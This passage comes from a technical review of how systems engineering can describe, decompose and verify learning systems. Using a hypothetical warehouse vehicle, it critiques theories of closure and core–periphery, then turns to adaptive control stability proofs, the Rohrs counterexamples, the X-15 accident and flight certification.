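This is a good reason to keep strict limits separate from scores, but it does not show that the larger state fails as a description. Osmani acknowledges that ordinary constrained learning can handle fixed limits, and makes a stronger claim about limits that depend on commitments the learner has accumulated. Even for these, Osmani says that a larger state could explicitly include the admissibility conditions, but argues that this would rebuild the theory's structure inside the state. The disagreement is mostly about which features a description should make visible.

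In the paper's worked example, a linear regression model moves between two regimes, and its parameters must stay within a fixed distance of a reference point. The vehicle could have a similar rule that keeps *θ* within 0.1 of 2.0. The rule would accept the updates from the first two clean stops and reject the third, which is the right result for the painted aisle. But on a dusty floor that allows a deceleration of only 1.0, the first stop would lower the estimate to 1.9 and the second to 1.81. The rule would reject the second update, even though that update would make the vehicle slower and safer. An upper limit of 2.1 with no lower limit avoids this problem. Osmani's theory allows either rule, and only the braking calculation shows which one is right for the vehicle.

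Osmani also defines maps between learning systems, called morphisms. A morphism matches the regimes, states, memories, observations and actions of one system to those of another, and it must match every admissible change to an admissible change. By applying this condition at each step, Osmani proves that a morphism also matches any admissible sequence of changes to an admissible sequence. A morphism could in principle connect a simulated fleet to a real one, but engineers would first have to show that every admissible change in the simulator corresponds to an admissible change on the warehouse floor. The theorem assumes this correspondence, and showing that it holds is the difficult part. For large neural networks, Osmani expects that exact checks of admissibility will often be impractical and that engineers will have to use approximate ones.

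### What a description is good for

Cody and Beling concede, as Mesarovic did, that the generality of Mesarovic's approach limits what anyone can deduce from it. A fair test of these theories is whether any of their theorems leads to an engineering decision that ordinary learning theory would not support.

The propositions in Cody and Beling's paper do not pass this test. Cody and Beling prove that a learning system is a cascade of two input-output systems, that a fuller version of it is a goal-seeking system, and that a transfer learning system is itself a learning system. They also prove that empirical risk minimisation, the standard method of choosing the parameters with the lowest average error on the data, is a special case of their definition. Each result shows that something fits a definition, and none would lead an engineer to change the vehicle. The paper does contain an inequality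 that bounds the error after a transfer, but its general form comes from existing statistical research.

Du Preez and colleagues offer definitions without theorems, and they leave the formal treatment of what a learner should retain and forget to future work. Osmani says that several results follow immediately from the paper's definitions and that the algebra behind its stability theorem is standard. Barros's equivalence proof is useful in practice because it shows that modellers can safely nest one changing network inside another. The proof applies equally whether or not the networks learn.

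A definition of similarity between systems might have helped engineers carry evidence over from one version of a system to the next. Du Preez and colleagues call two systems homomorphic if one map relates their inputs and another relates their outputs. They use such a map to connect a detector that reports only "normal" or "fraudulent" to a later one that distinguishes four types of fraud. But the maps need not preserve which output goes with which input. A vehicle with working brakes and one with none have the same possible speeds and stopping distances, so they would count as homomorphic. Evidence about safety depends on behaviour, which Du Preez and colleagues treat separately.

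The descriptions still have practical value. Fitting the vehicle to these definitions showed that its records need an order, that floor type may belong among the inputs, and that someone must choose a starting estimate for each new vehicle. Du Preez and colleagues observe that teams may settle a system's inputs and outputs long before they design the algorithm, whose success depends heavily on those choices. A precise description can help teams make such decisions earlier, while they are still easy to change. This is close to the use Mesarovic intended for his theory.

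Verification needs other information. A second hypothetical warehouse has no painted aisles, and every floor in it allows a deceleration between 2.0 and 2.5. Each new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the latest floor's deceleration, so *θ* can never leave that range. With 2.0 metres of clear floor, the controller will never permit more than 2.18 metres per second, and on the worst floor the vehicle will stop within 1.84 metres. This proves that the vehicle will stop in time at that clearance, whatever sequence of floors it meets. The proof does not extend to every clearance. With 3.0 metres of clear floor and an estimate close to 2.5, the vehicle could need 3.03 metres to stop.

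The same vehicle with the same update rule fails in the first warehouse after three clean stops. Its description as a learning system, from *A* to *Y*, is identical in both warehouses, and only the floors differ. The proof combined the range of the floors with the braking formula and a limit on how far the estimate can move. Describing how a system learns is therefore a separate problem from verifying what it will do, and existing systems theory has largely solved only the first.

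## Can a learning system still be designed in separate parts?

The warehouse vehicle's engineers split its stopping requirement among the sensor, the brakes and the predictor so that three teams could work separately. Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022), in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, argue that AI systems undermine this way of working. They focus on general intelligence, but their argument applies to any component whose outputs affect its later inputs through its surroundings, including the vehicle's predictor.

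### The argument against decomposition

According to Cody and colleagues, decomposition and recomposition, the two halves of the V-model, both rely on a clean separation of inputs and outputs. If a component's outputs do not affect its later inputs, a property established in bench tests should still hold in the finished system. But people expect AI systems to influence their environments and, through them, themselves. Cody and colleagues therefore doubt that engineers can treat an AI system as an ordinary component. They prefer to see intelligence as a property of the relation between a system and its environment, so no team could build it into one component alone.

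A small change to the vehicle shows the loop. Brakes heat up more when the vehicle stops from a higher speed, so suppose the predictor keeps two estimates of deceleration, one for stops from 1.9 metres per second or more and one for stops from lower speeds. Both estimates start at 2.0 and follow the usual update rule. The aisles are crowded, so the vehicle never has more than 2.0 metres of clear floor.

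The vehicle spends a morning in the painted aisle, where the floor allows a deceleration of only 1.5 metres per second squared. It always stops in time, but after seven fast stops the high-speed estimate has fallen to 1.74. At 1.9 metres per second, the predicted stopping distance plus the margin is now 2.01 metres, so the controller rules out the whole upper range of speeds. In the afternoon the vehicle returns to clean floor, which allows a deceleration of 2.5 and a speed of almost 2.2 metres per second. But only fast stops update the high-speed estimate, and the vehicle no longer makes any, so the estimate stays too low and the vehicle stays just under 1.9 metres per second indefinitely.

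An estimate that is too high tends to correct itself because the vehicle keeps driving fast and recording stops from high speed, although one of those stops may end in a collision. An estimate that is too low can persist indefinitely. A bench test of the predictor would miss this problem because the tester supplies data from high-speed stops regardless of what the predictor outputs.

A simple repair would be for the vehicle to stop from 2.0 metres per second once a week in an empty bay with 3 metres of clear floor, which is enough even on dust. One stop on clean floor raises the estimate to 1.82 and reopens the upper range. But the route planner has to send the vehicle to the bay, so the predictor's team must place a requirement on the route planner's team. The loop has exposed a missing requirement between the two parts, but the teams can still build them separately.

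Engineers have long divided systems that contain feedback into parts. A thermostat controls a heater, which changes the room temperature that the thermostat measures, yet different companies can make the two devices. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) makes a similar point about machine learning by noting that much of dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time, relates a system without its feedback loop to the same system with it, and that the loop may be beneficial.

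Learning loops can be analyzed in the same way. In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, Veprikov and Afanasyev (2024) combine data collection, training and the delivery of predictions to users in one dynamical model. They prove which probability distributions the process can approach when the feedback is positive and when it is negative, and their experiments on two synthetic data sets agree with the theory. This supports Cody and colleagues' view that somebody has to study the loop as a whole, and suggests that much of that study can use existing mathematics.

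How much a loop weakens a component's guarantee depends on the kind of guarantee. A guarantee for every possible input holds even when the inputs depend on the outputs. For example, the proof for the second warehouse covered any sequence of its floors at 2.0 metres of clearance, including sequences caused by the vehicle's own earlier stops.

A statistical guarantee is more fragile. An error rate from a thousand ordinary stops describes a particular mix of speeds and floors, and that mix changes once the predictions influence it. Engineers usually assess large neural networks by their average performance on test data, so the argument against decomposition is strong for these networks. But parts can also be composed through contracts, which pair a component's assumptions with its guarantees, so the argument does not show that decomposition in general requires inputs to be independent of outputs.

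Cody and colleagues also cite neural networks as evidence that traditional engineering has a flawed formal foundation. Engineers specify almost every deep network as a chain of functions that pass information from layer to layer, although people want very different outcomes from different networks. But the specification for a bolt is also much the same in a bridge and in a bicycle. A description of a trained component's layers doesn't give the requirement it must meet. The predictor, for example, must not understate the stopping distance by more than 0.4 metres, and that requirement can be stated without describing layers.

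### Drawing the boundary around the loop

If a loop runs through the environment, engineers can enlarge the system until it contains the loop. Shadab, Cody and colleagues (2023) develop this idea in *A Systems-Theoretical Formalization of Closed Systems*. They combine a system of interest with part of its surroundings, the inner environment, to form a "context system". Everything else is the outer environment. In the warehouse, the context system might consist of the vehicle, the floors and the route planner, with the cleaners and customers in the outer environment.

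A strictly closed system has no inputs or outputs, and perhaps only the universe qualifies. Shadab and colleagues therefore define two weaker kinds of closure. A context system has functional closure if its behaviour depends only on a minimal set *M* of inputs and outputs, nothing else from the outer environment can influence it, and none of its other outputs can affect the outer environment. The definition needs to limit what *M* may contain, because otherwise an engineer could put every influential input and output into *M* and declare any system closed.

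They also express closure in terms of information. Entropy, written *H*, measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely cases has 3. Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning *y* reduces the uncertainty about *x*:

*I*(*x*; *y*) = *H*(*x*) − *H*(*x* | *y*).

Here *H*(*x* | *y*) is the uncertainty about *x* that remains for someone who knows *y*. Similarly, *I*(*x*; *y* | *z*) is what *y* adds for someone who already knows *z*. Let *s* be the present state of the context system, *s*′ its next state and *e* the present state of the outer environment. The two definitions are then

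functional closure: *I*(*s*′; *e*) = 0

informational closure: *I*(*s*′; *e* | *s*) = 0.

The informational version is older. *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) credits it to Bertschinger and colleagues (2006), who wanted to capture the idea of a system one can describe without referring to its environment.

Informational closure allows the environment to affect the system, as long as the effect can be predicted from the system's state. Suppose a manager picks the cleaners' nights at random and stores the full list in the vehicles' shared map. A visit tonight improves tomorrow's grip, so *I*(*s*′; *e*) is above zero and functional closure fails. But the map already lists the visit, so watching the cleaners arrive adds no information, and *I*(*s*′; *e* | *s*) can still be zero. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer,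 Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) states that closure "does not require causal independence".

The information formula for functional closure fails in a small example. A vehicle is on route A or route B with equal probability, and a dispatcher outside the context system has a button that switches it to the other route. The dispatcher tosses a separate fair coin to decide whether to press the button.

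| Present route | Button | Next route |
|---|---|---|
| A | Not pressed | A |
| A | Pressed | B |
| B | Not pressed | B |
| B | Pressed | A |

This is the exclusive-or function. Someone who knows only that the dispatcher pressed the button still can't tell whether the next route is A or B. So *I*(*s*′; *e*) = 0, and the formula classifies the vehicle as functionally closed, even though the dispatcher determines whether it changes route.

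The example also contradicts two of the paper's other results. Shadab and colleagues state that in a functionally closed system the present state supplies all the information in the next state, but in the example the present route alone supplies none of it. They also conclude that functional closure is a special form of informational closure. But given the present route, the button fully determines the next one, so *I*(*s*′; *e* | *s*) is 1 bit and the system is not informationally closed.

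Krakauer and colleagues, whom Shadab and colleagues cite, give exclusive-or as the standard example of a system and environment that determine the next state only together. The fault lies in translating the original wording into terms of information, because that wording rules out any outside influence beyond *M* and would exclude the button unless *M* contained it.

Shadab and colleagues then derive a theorem that is supposed to give the least information an informationally closed system must share with its environment:

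*I*(*s*; *e*) ≥ *H*(*s*′, *s*) − *H*(*s*′, *s* | *e*).

The right-hand side is the information that *e* gives about both states together. The chain rule, which breaks joint information into steps, splits it into *I*(*s*; *e*) + *I*(*s*′; *e* | *s*). Cancelling *I*(*s*; *e*) on both sides leaves

0 ≥ *I*(*s*′; *e* | *s*).

Conditional mutual information is never negative, so the inequality holds exactly when *I*(*s*′; *e* | *s*) = 0, which is the definition of informational closure. The theorem is correct, but it gives no bound beyond this definition.

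Shadab and colleagues offer the inequality as a design constraint, in which the shared information should reach the minimum on the right-hand side while costs set an upper limit. But this minimum is always the shared information plus *I*(*s*′; *e* | *s*), so an engineer can't use it to work out in advance how many bits are enough. How predictable the route is depends on which facts the system has. If the vehicle's memory held the dispatcher's next decision, the route would be predictable. A sensor that read the dispatcher's badge number would increase the shared information without helping anyone predict the route.

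The definition of informational closure remains sound and can help engineers decide where to draw a boundary. Krakauer and colleagues suggest enlarging a system piece by piece and recalculating *I*(*s*′; *e* | *s*) each time. Bringing the route planner inside the boundary removes its choices as an outside influence, but the customers' orders that drive those choices become a new one. The enlarged system is more closed only if the influence removed is greater than the one added. The method shows where unpredictable influences enter but not how, as Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge.

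### The Law of Requisite Variety

Closure concerns what enters a system. Cody and colleagues turn to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby for a limit on what a system can do about it. Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety compares the variety of disturbances with the variety of responses available to a regulator, meaning whatever is supposed to keep the outcome steady. They measure variety as entropy and write the law as

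min *V*(outcomes) = max{*V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses), 0}.

Suppose the vehicle must stop on a painted mark, and eight kinds of floor occur equally often, which makes 3 bits of disturbance. The brakes have four force settings, or 2 bits of response, and each setting stops the vehicle at a different point on each floor. Each setting must therefore be used for two floors on average. At best, every setting stops the vehicle on the mark on one of its floors and 10 centimetres beyond it on the other. The vehicle then stops at these two points equally often, which leaves 3 − 2 = 1 bit of outcome variety.

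Learning can help the vehicle reach this limit but not go below it. A vehicle that starts with a poor choice of settings may stop in eight places. As it learns which setting suits which floor, it can bring the number down to two, but it can't add a fifth setting. If the component that learns controls only a small part of a machine, the rest of the machine still determines how much learning can help.

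The law covers only the number of different outcomes, not whether they are good or bad. A vehicle that hit the shelf on every floor would have no outcome variety, while one that stopped at ten different safe distances would have plenty. For a requirement such as "stop before any obstacle", engineers also need to know which outcomes are possible.

*Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (Shadab, Cody and colleagues, 2025) states a stronger version, in which a stable system must have at least as much variety as its context. Heylighen and Joslyn reject this as a general rule in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*. They subtract a further term, *K*, for disturbances that passive buffering absorbs without a response. Their example is a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, speeding up or slowing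 down its random movements.

The vehicle could also have a buffer, such as a low kerb just past the mark that catches the wheels and rolls them back onto the mark. All eight floors would then produce the same outcome with the same four settings. In this case *K* is 1 bit and the minimum falls to zero. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss options. The kerb is one such option. It is cheaper than a new brake, and because it doesn't learn, it adds no learned behaviour to verify.

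### Core and periphery

Cody and colleagues use variety to motivate a different way of dividing a system. Instead of separating components by function, they separate what stays the same over an interval from what changes. If *X* and *Y* are the sets of inputs and outputs at the start, and *X*′ and *Y*′ are the sets at the end, then

periphery = {*X*′ \ *X*, *Y*′ \ *Y*}

core = {*X*, *Y*} \ periphery,

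where the backslash means "without". In words, the core contains the elements that are identical at both times, and the periphery contains those that are not.

The definition works for additions. Suppose the warehouse lays a rubber floor in February. Rubber is a new input, so it belongs to the periphery for the interval from January to March. If the floor is still there in April, rubber belongs to the core for the interval from March to April. Cody and colleagues propose tracking elements this way to see how a system absorbs novelty. But the formula does not capture removals because it only subtracts the old sets from the new ones, so tearing up the rubber floor in May would add nothing to the periphery.

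More seriously, the definition can miss learning itself. Suppose a vehicle encounters clean and dusty floors and can drive fast or slowly. On Monday it drives fast on clean floors and slowly on dusty ones, and by Friday it has learned to do the opposite. Its sets of inputs and outputs are the same on both days, so both set differences are empty. The periphery is therefore empty, and the definition places the whole vehicle in the core even though its behaviour has reversed.

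The original vehicle fails its test in the painted aisle after ten clean stops. Its periphery is also empty if the engineers defined its inputs and outputs as ranges of distances and speeds wide enough to cover its behaviour before and after those stops.

Engineers could fix this within systems theory. Mesarovic defined a system as a set of input-output pairs, so they could compare those pairs instead of the separate sets of inputs and outputs. On Monday the pairs are (clean, fast) and (dusty, slow), and on Friday they are (clean, slow) and (dusty, fast). The two days have no pair in common, so the core is empty, which is the correct result.

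This version would be too sensitive for the real predictor, since every update slightly changes the speed for almost every clearance. The engineers would have to choose a tolerance, for instance counting a pair as unchanged if the speed changes by less than 0.01 metres per second. They would have to base the tolerance on the braking calculation, which again requires knowledge of the particular machine.

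Cody and colleagues depart from their own formula when they discuss neural networks. They place the functions that pass information between layers in the core, and the parameter values and training data in the periphery. They say decomposition still works for the core because its input-output relations are stable enough for functional requirements. This greatly narrows the argument against decomposition. In the vehicle, the core would include the sensor, the brakes, the braking formula and the update rule, leaving out only the learned estimate. Abstract learning systems theory already separates parameters from the functions that use them, so engineers can make this division without the new definition.

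### The ResNet-50 experiment

In their 2025 paper, Shadab and colleagues looked for a core and a periphery in a real network. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in 10 classes. Training ran for 40 epochs, or passes through the training data, and after each one they recorded the weights (learned parameters) of the fully connected part of the network. They then retrained the same network for 40 epochs on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, to represent a change in the network's surroundings.

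To measure the effect, Shadab and colleagues calculated an entropy for each layer. They treated the layer's weights as a matrix and found its singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. They then divided each value by the total, so that the results added up to 1, and used these as the probabilities in the entropy formula. The entropy of at least three layers changed very little during the retraining, while that of the middle layers changed most. They identify the steady layers with the core and the others with the periphery, and conclude that even simple AI models display the core-periphery pattern.

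Retraining did affect some layers more than others by this measure, but that is weak evidence for the theory, because almost any uneven change would produce a steadier group and a less steady one. A second retraining run on CIFAR-10 would have shown how far the layers drift when the data stay the same. Two more runs, one with the supposed core held fixed and one with the middle layers held fixed, would have shown whether the distinction matters for performance.

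Like the definition, the entropy measure can miss some changes. For example, a layer with two signals might double the first and leave the second alone, then after retraining leave the first alone and double the second. The singular values are 2 and 1 in both cases, so the entropy stays at 0.92 bits. The measure would count this layer as perfectly steady even though it now does something different.

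The experiment also lacks the feedback loop that motivated the argument. The researchers chose both data sets, and the network's predictions could not affect which images it saw next. Retraining between two fixed data sets is more like issuing a new release than learning in operation. Shadab and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration and say they did not aim to assess the practical use of modelling the layers this way. They add that the idea best suits systems that are strongly coupled to their context.

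Their paper also tries to define which part of a system dominates. A system is core-dominant if its core has at least as much entropy as its periphery, *H*(*C*) ≥ *H*(*P*). From this they derive the chain

*H*(*P* | *C*) ≤ *H*(*P*) ≤ *H*(*C* | *P*) ≤ *H*(*C*).

If the core and the periphery each consist of one fair bit, and the two bits are always equal, then each has an entropy of 1 bit and the system counts as core-dominant. But the periphery's bit determines the core's, so *H*(*C* | *P*) is zero, and the middle inequality in the chain becomes 1 ≤ 0, which is false.

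The middle inequality can also fail when the two entropies differ. If the core has three independent fair bits and the periphery holds copies of two of them, *H*(*C*) is 3 and *H*(*P*) is 2, but *H*(*C* | *P*) is only 1. The inequality holds only when the core's entropy exceeds the periphery's by at least the information they share. It always holds for a core-dominant system whose core and periphery are independent, but Shadab and colleagues recommend dividing systems into core and periphery because engineers would not have to assume that parts are independent. The corresponding chain of inequalities for periphery-dominant systems also fails for the earlier pair of equal bits.

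### What survives, and what its authors leave open

A narrower version of the original warning still holds. When a component's outputs influence its later inputs, statistical evidence from a test bench may not apply in the finished system, so engineers have to analyse the feedback loop. For the vehicle, this analysis added one requirement for the route planner. A network that selects its own data in thousands of ways would be much harder to analyse, and its engineers might not find every requirement in advance. They could still design it in parts wherever they could prove a guarantee for every input the loop might produce.

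Engineers could also use informational closure to check a fleet's logs for outside events that help predict a vehicle's next state when its present state is already known. In the example of the two routes, enough records of the button would reveal the dispatcher's influence. Finding that outside events add almost nothing to the prediction would be less informative, because the finding would cover only the conditions in the logs. The calculation also needs far more data when the state includes millions of learned parameters.

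Researchers in the programme have left much of the practical work for later. In 2022, Cody and colleagues called for a test on a system with general intelligence, a longer treatment with theorems, a point-by-point comparison with traditional methods, and research on how boundaries between closely coupled systems move. In 2023, Shadab and colleagues set aside the question of where the information shared by a system and its environment comes from, although they considered causal relations necessary for engineering applications. The 2025 paper suggests that core and periphery could guide the specification of modules and interfaces, but does not try to work out how.

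Shadab's doctoral dissertation, *Closed System Precepts in Systems Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), brings this research together and illustrates the practical use of closure with a hypothetical example. In a talk with the same title that March, Shadab said the limitations included a lack of evidence from real intelligent systems, no firm decision about what to measure in them, and a formalism still too abstract for engineering applications. Plans for future work included revisiting verification and validation.

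## What does adaptive control show about proofs for changing systems?

Since the 1960s, control engineers have proved theorems about machines that change during operation, using more concrete tools than closure or core and periphery. Control theory studies how to steer a physical system, called the plant, by measuring its behavior and correcting it. An adaptive controller also adjusts its own parameters as it runs. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) dates the first method for designing such controllers around a stability proof to 1966. Full proofs for controllers that work in discrete time steps, as computers do, came at the end of the 1970s and assumed ideal conditions.

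### A proof with one unknown number

Suppose the warehouse vehicle has to reverse with a trailer. Any small angle between the two grows unless the steering corrects it, and a short trailer swings round faster than a long one. If *x* is the angle in degrees and *u* is the effect of the steering, then for small angles

*dx*/*dt* = *ax* + *u*,

where *dx*/*dt* is the rate at which the angle changes. At a reversing speed of 1 metre per second, *a* is roughly 1 divided by the trailer's length in metres. The controller has no information about which trailer it is pulling, so *a* is unknown.

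The engineers describe the behaviour they want with a reference model, an imaginary trailer whose angle *x*ₘ moves smoothly towards the requested angle *r*:

*dx*ₘ/*dt* = −*m*·*x*ₘ + *m*·*r*.

They choose the positive number *m*, and a larger *m* means a quicker response. The controller and its update rule are

*u* = −*kx* + *m*·*r*

*dk*/*dt* = *g*·*e*·*x*, where *e* = *x* − *x*ₘ.

Here *k* is the learned parameter, *e* is the tracking error, and the positive number *g* sets the speed of learning. With *k* = *a* + *m*, the real trailer would obey the same equation as the model. Let *p* = *k* − *a* − *m* be the amount by which *k* is wrong. Substituting *u* into the plant equation gives *dx*/*dt* = −*mx* − *px* + *m*·*r*, and subtracting the reference model leaves

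*de*/*dt* = −*me* − *px*.

Nobody can calculate *p*, because it contains *a*. The proof gets round this with a method from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, which is to find a quantity that can't be negative and can't increase, like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction. For this controller the quantity is

*V* = *e*²/2 + *p*²/(2*g*).

Since *a* is constant, *p* changes at the same rate as *k*. Therefore

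*dV*/*dt* = *e*·(−*me* − *px*) + *p*·(*g*·*e*·*x*)/*g* = −*me*² − *pex* + *pex* = −*me*².

The two terms containing the unknown *p* cancel, and the engineers chose the update rule so that they would.

Because *V* never rises, *e* and *k* stay within fixed limits. If *r* is also bounded, so are *x*ₘ, *x*, *u* and the error's rate of change. *V* can't fall below zero, so the total of *me*² over all time is at most the starting value of *V*. With that total finite and its rate of change bounded, the error can't keep returning in ever-narrower spikes, so it must go to zero, by Barbalat's lemma. The result holds for every constant *a* and every bounded request, whatever values *k* passes through.

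To calculate a bound on the error, the engineers need a limit on *a*. Suppose every trailer is at least a metre long, so *a* is at most 1, and let *m* = 2 and *g* = 1. If *k* starts at 0 and the trailer starts 1 degree away from the model, *V* starts at no more than 1/2 + 9/2 = 5. The error can then never exceed √10, or about 3.2 degrees. *Measures and LMIs for Adaptive Control Validation* (2020) objects that in practice this kind of analysis guarantees only what happens in the long run. In the trailer example, it does limit the error at every moment, but it doesn't limit how long the error takes to become small.

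Nor does the proof show that *k* reaches *a* + *m*. If the request is always zero and the model starts at zero, the equations keep (*k* − *a*)² + *g*·*x*² constant. As the angle shrinks to zero, *k* settles at

*a* + √((*k*₀ − *a*)² + *g*·*x*₀²),

where *k*₀ and *x*₀ are the starting values. For a one-metre trailer the correct value is 3. Starting from *k*₀ = 0, the controller settles at 2.41 if the trailer begins 1 degree out and at 3.24 if it begins 2 degrees out. It straightens the trailer both times. But an engineer who worked backwards from 2.41 would conclude that the trailer was 2.4 metres long, so another component should not rely on the learned value as a measurement.

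### The Rohrs counterexamples

The proof assumes that the equation describes the plant exactly and that the sensor measures the true angle. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) simulated what happens without these assumptions. Unmodelled dynamics are behaviour that the equation leaves out, such as a part flexing or a motor lagging. They added one fast, heavily damped component to a simple simulated plant, whose controller adjusted two parameters under a rule that earlier researchers had proved stable.

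| Requested output | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1*t* | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8*t* | None | No instability observed |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1*t* | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8*t* | Output seems to settle, then instability |
| 0 | 3.0 | Output settles for a long time, then instability |

At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's response lags by half a cycle, so each correction pushes it in the wrong direction. The adaptation strengthens these corrections until the oscillation sustains itself.

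The last two rows show a slower failure called parameter drift, which the trailer can reproduce. Suppose its sensor always reads half a degree too high and the request is zero. The controller steers by the reading *y* = *x* + 0.5. For a given *k* the trailer comes to rest with a reading of

*y* = −0.5*a*/(*k* − *a*),

which is −0.25 degrees for *a* = 1 and *k* = 3. The reading serves as both the error and the angle in the update rule, so *k* rises at the rate *g*·*y*². A larger *k* shrinks the reading but never brings it to zero, and *k* goes on rising without limit.

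An ideal trailer is stable for any *k* above *a*. But if the steering responds a tenth of a second late, a *k* above about 15 makes the trailer swing from side to side with growing force. With *g* = 1, *k* reaches 15 in roughly an hour. For most of that hour the reading moves closer to zero, so anyone watching it would think the controller was improving.

Halving the sensor's error would cut *y*² to a quarter and extend the time to instability from one hour to four. Rohrs and colleagues report the same pattern: the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output. Filtering the signal therefore only postpones the failure. They concluded that engineers should consider these algorithms only with a safeguard, such as a switch to a stable backup controller.

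The simulated plants broke the theorems' assumptions, so these results do not contradict the theorems. But every physical plant has some unmodelled dynamics and some disturbance, which means the theorems as they stood did not apply to any real machine.

### Dead zones, projection and excitation

One repair is a dead zone, which stops the update while the error is small. If the trailer's controller ignores readings within 0.3 degrees of zero, *k* stops creeping upward once it passes about 2.7, but the engineers give up the guarantee that the error goes to zero. They also need to know how large a disturbance to expect, because a sensor that read 5 degrees too high would push *k* past 15 before the dead zone stopped the update.

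Projection keeps the learned parameter within a range that the engineers choose in advance. Since *a* is at most 1, the correct *k* is at most 3, and they might set an upper limit of 5. The original proof still holds. When the limit blocks an upward step, *k* is already above its correct value, so *p* is positive, and *ex* is positive because the rule would otherwise have raised *k*. With the update switched off, *dV*/*dt* is −*me*² − *pex*, so *V* falls faster than it would with the update on.

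Extending the proof to unmodelled dynamics took longer. The MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* reports that researchers laid the foundations in the early 1980s, but that practically useful stability margins remained an open problem. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, offers a solution that uses a smooth form of projection. The solution covers linear plants that do not change over time and whose states the controller can measure.

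The control theorist Karl Johan Åström, whose commentary was printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, explained the drift differently. A constant request contains enough information to determine one parameter, but their controller was adjusting two, which could drift along a curve of equally good values. His remedy was persistent excitation, a request that varies enough to determine every parameter. The trailer has only one parameter, but a request of zero gives the controller no information about it. If the request is 5 degrees, the faulty sensor no longer causes drift, and *k* settles at *a* + *m* − 0.5*a*/5, or 2.9.

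The drawback is that the vehicle must sometimes hold its trailer at an angle when it could otherwise reverse straight, much as the predictor with two speed ranges needed a weekly fast stop in an empty bay. Åström suggested monitoring the excitation and, when it is too weak, adding small test movements or switching the adaptation off. His summary was "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues accepted that excitation helps, but warned that even then a controller may tolerate only extremely small disturbances. The two sides disagreed more about what caused the failures than about how to prevent them, since both wanted the excitation at low frequencies, where the engineers' model is accurate.

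### The X-15

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968. Its tail surfaces had little effect in the thin air at the top of its climb, but a strong effect minutes later on the way down. One of the three aircraft carried an adaptive controller, the MH-96, described in NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). The controller raised its gain, or how strongly it corrected errors, until the aircraft began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. Over 65 flights and at altitudes up to 354,200 feet, it gave the pilots a nearly constant response in almost all aerodynamic conditions. Its designers had not needed accurate aerodynamic data.

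The rule depended on detecting that small oscillation. A large command could push the electronics to their limits and mask the oscillation, making the gain rise when it should have fallen. NASA's report describes two flights in which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The update rule was responding to a misleading signal, as the trailer's rule did when its sensor was faulty.

Major Michael Adams died on 15 November 1967 when the aircraft broke up. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight. A minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Malfunction lights came on, the nose drifted off course, and about four minutes into the flight Adams reported a spin. He came out of the spin upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds later the adaptive controller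 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate, and within another 17 seconds the aircraft was breaking up.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that these oscillations produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams would probably have prevented them by disengaging the controller. They also blame untested equipment, a cockpit instrument with two easily confused modes, and ground controllers who continued the mission despite clear signs of trouble. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014), Dennehy, Orr and colleagues call the crash the only fatal accident to a crewed aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

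The accident is poor evidence against stability proofs, because the Air Force ordered the MH-96 controller in 1959, seven years before the first design with such a proof. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky used simulations to test whether a modern controller with a proof would have saved the aircraft. They modelled the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft was lost with the old controller but completed the manoeuvre with the new one. From this they argue that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have ended safely with the new design.

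That conclusion goes too far, because the simulated fault was of the kind that the proof covers. The new controller's equations include an unknown loss of control effectiveness and a limit on how far the surfaces can move. The proof does not cover a pilot misreading an instrument or a ground crew failing to warn him. Dydek and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

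NASA later gave adaptation a smaller role. The controller for its Space Launch System rocket adds an adaptive part to a conventional controller with fixed gains. The adaptive part strengthens the response when the tracking error grows too large and weakens it when undesirable frequencies appear. In 2013, engineers tested it in more than 100 simulated ascents on an F/A-18 jet programmed to respond like the rocket. NASA (2015) describes the algorithm as simple, predictable and directly tied to classical stability margins, the standard measures of how much error a fixed controller tolerates.

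### Fitting the proofs to software rules

Civil aviation has been more cautious. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) blamed the certification process for the lack of commercial flight controllers that learn. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) traced the difficulty of certification to the principle that engineers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates.

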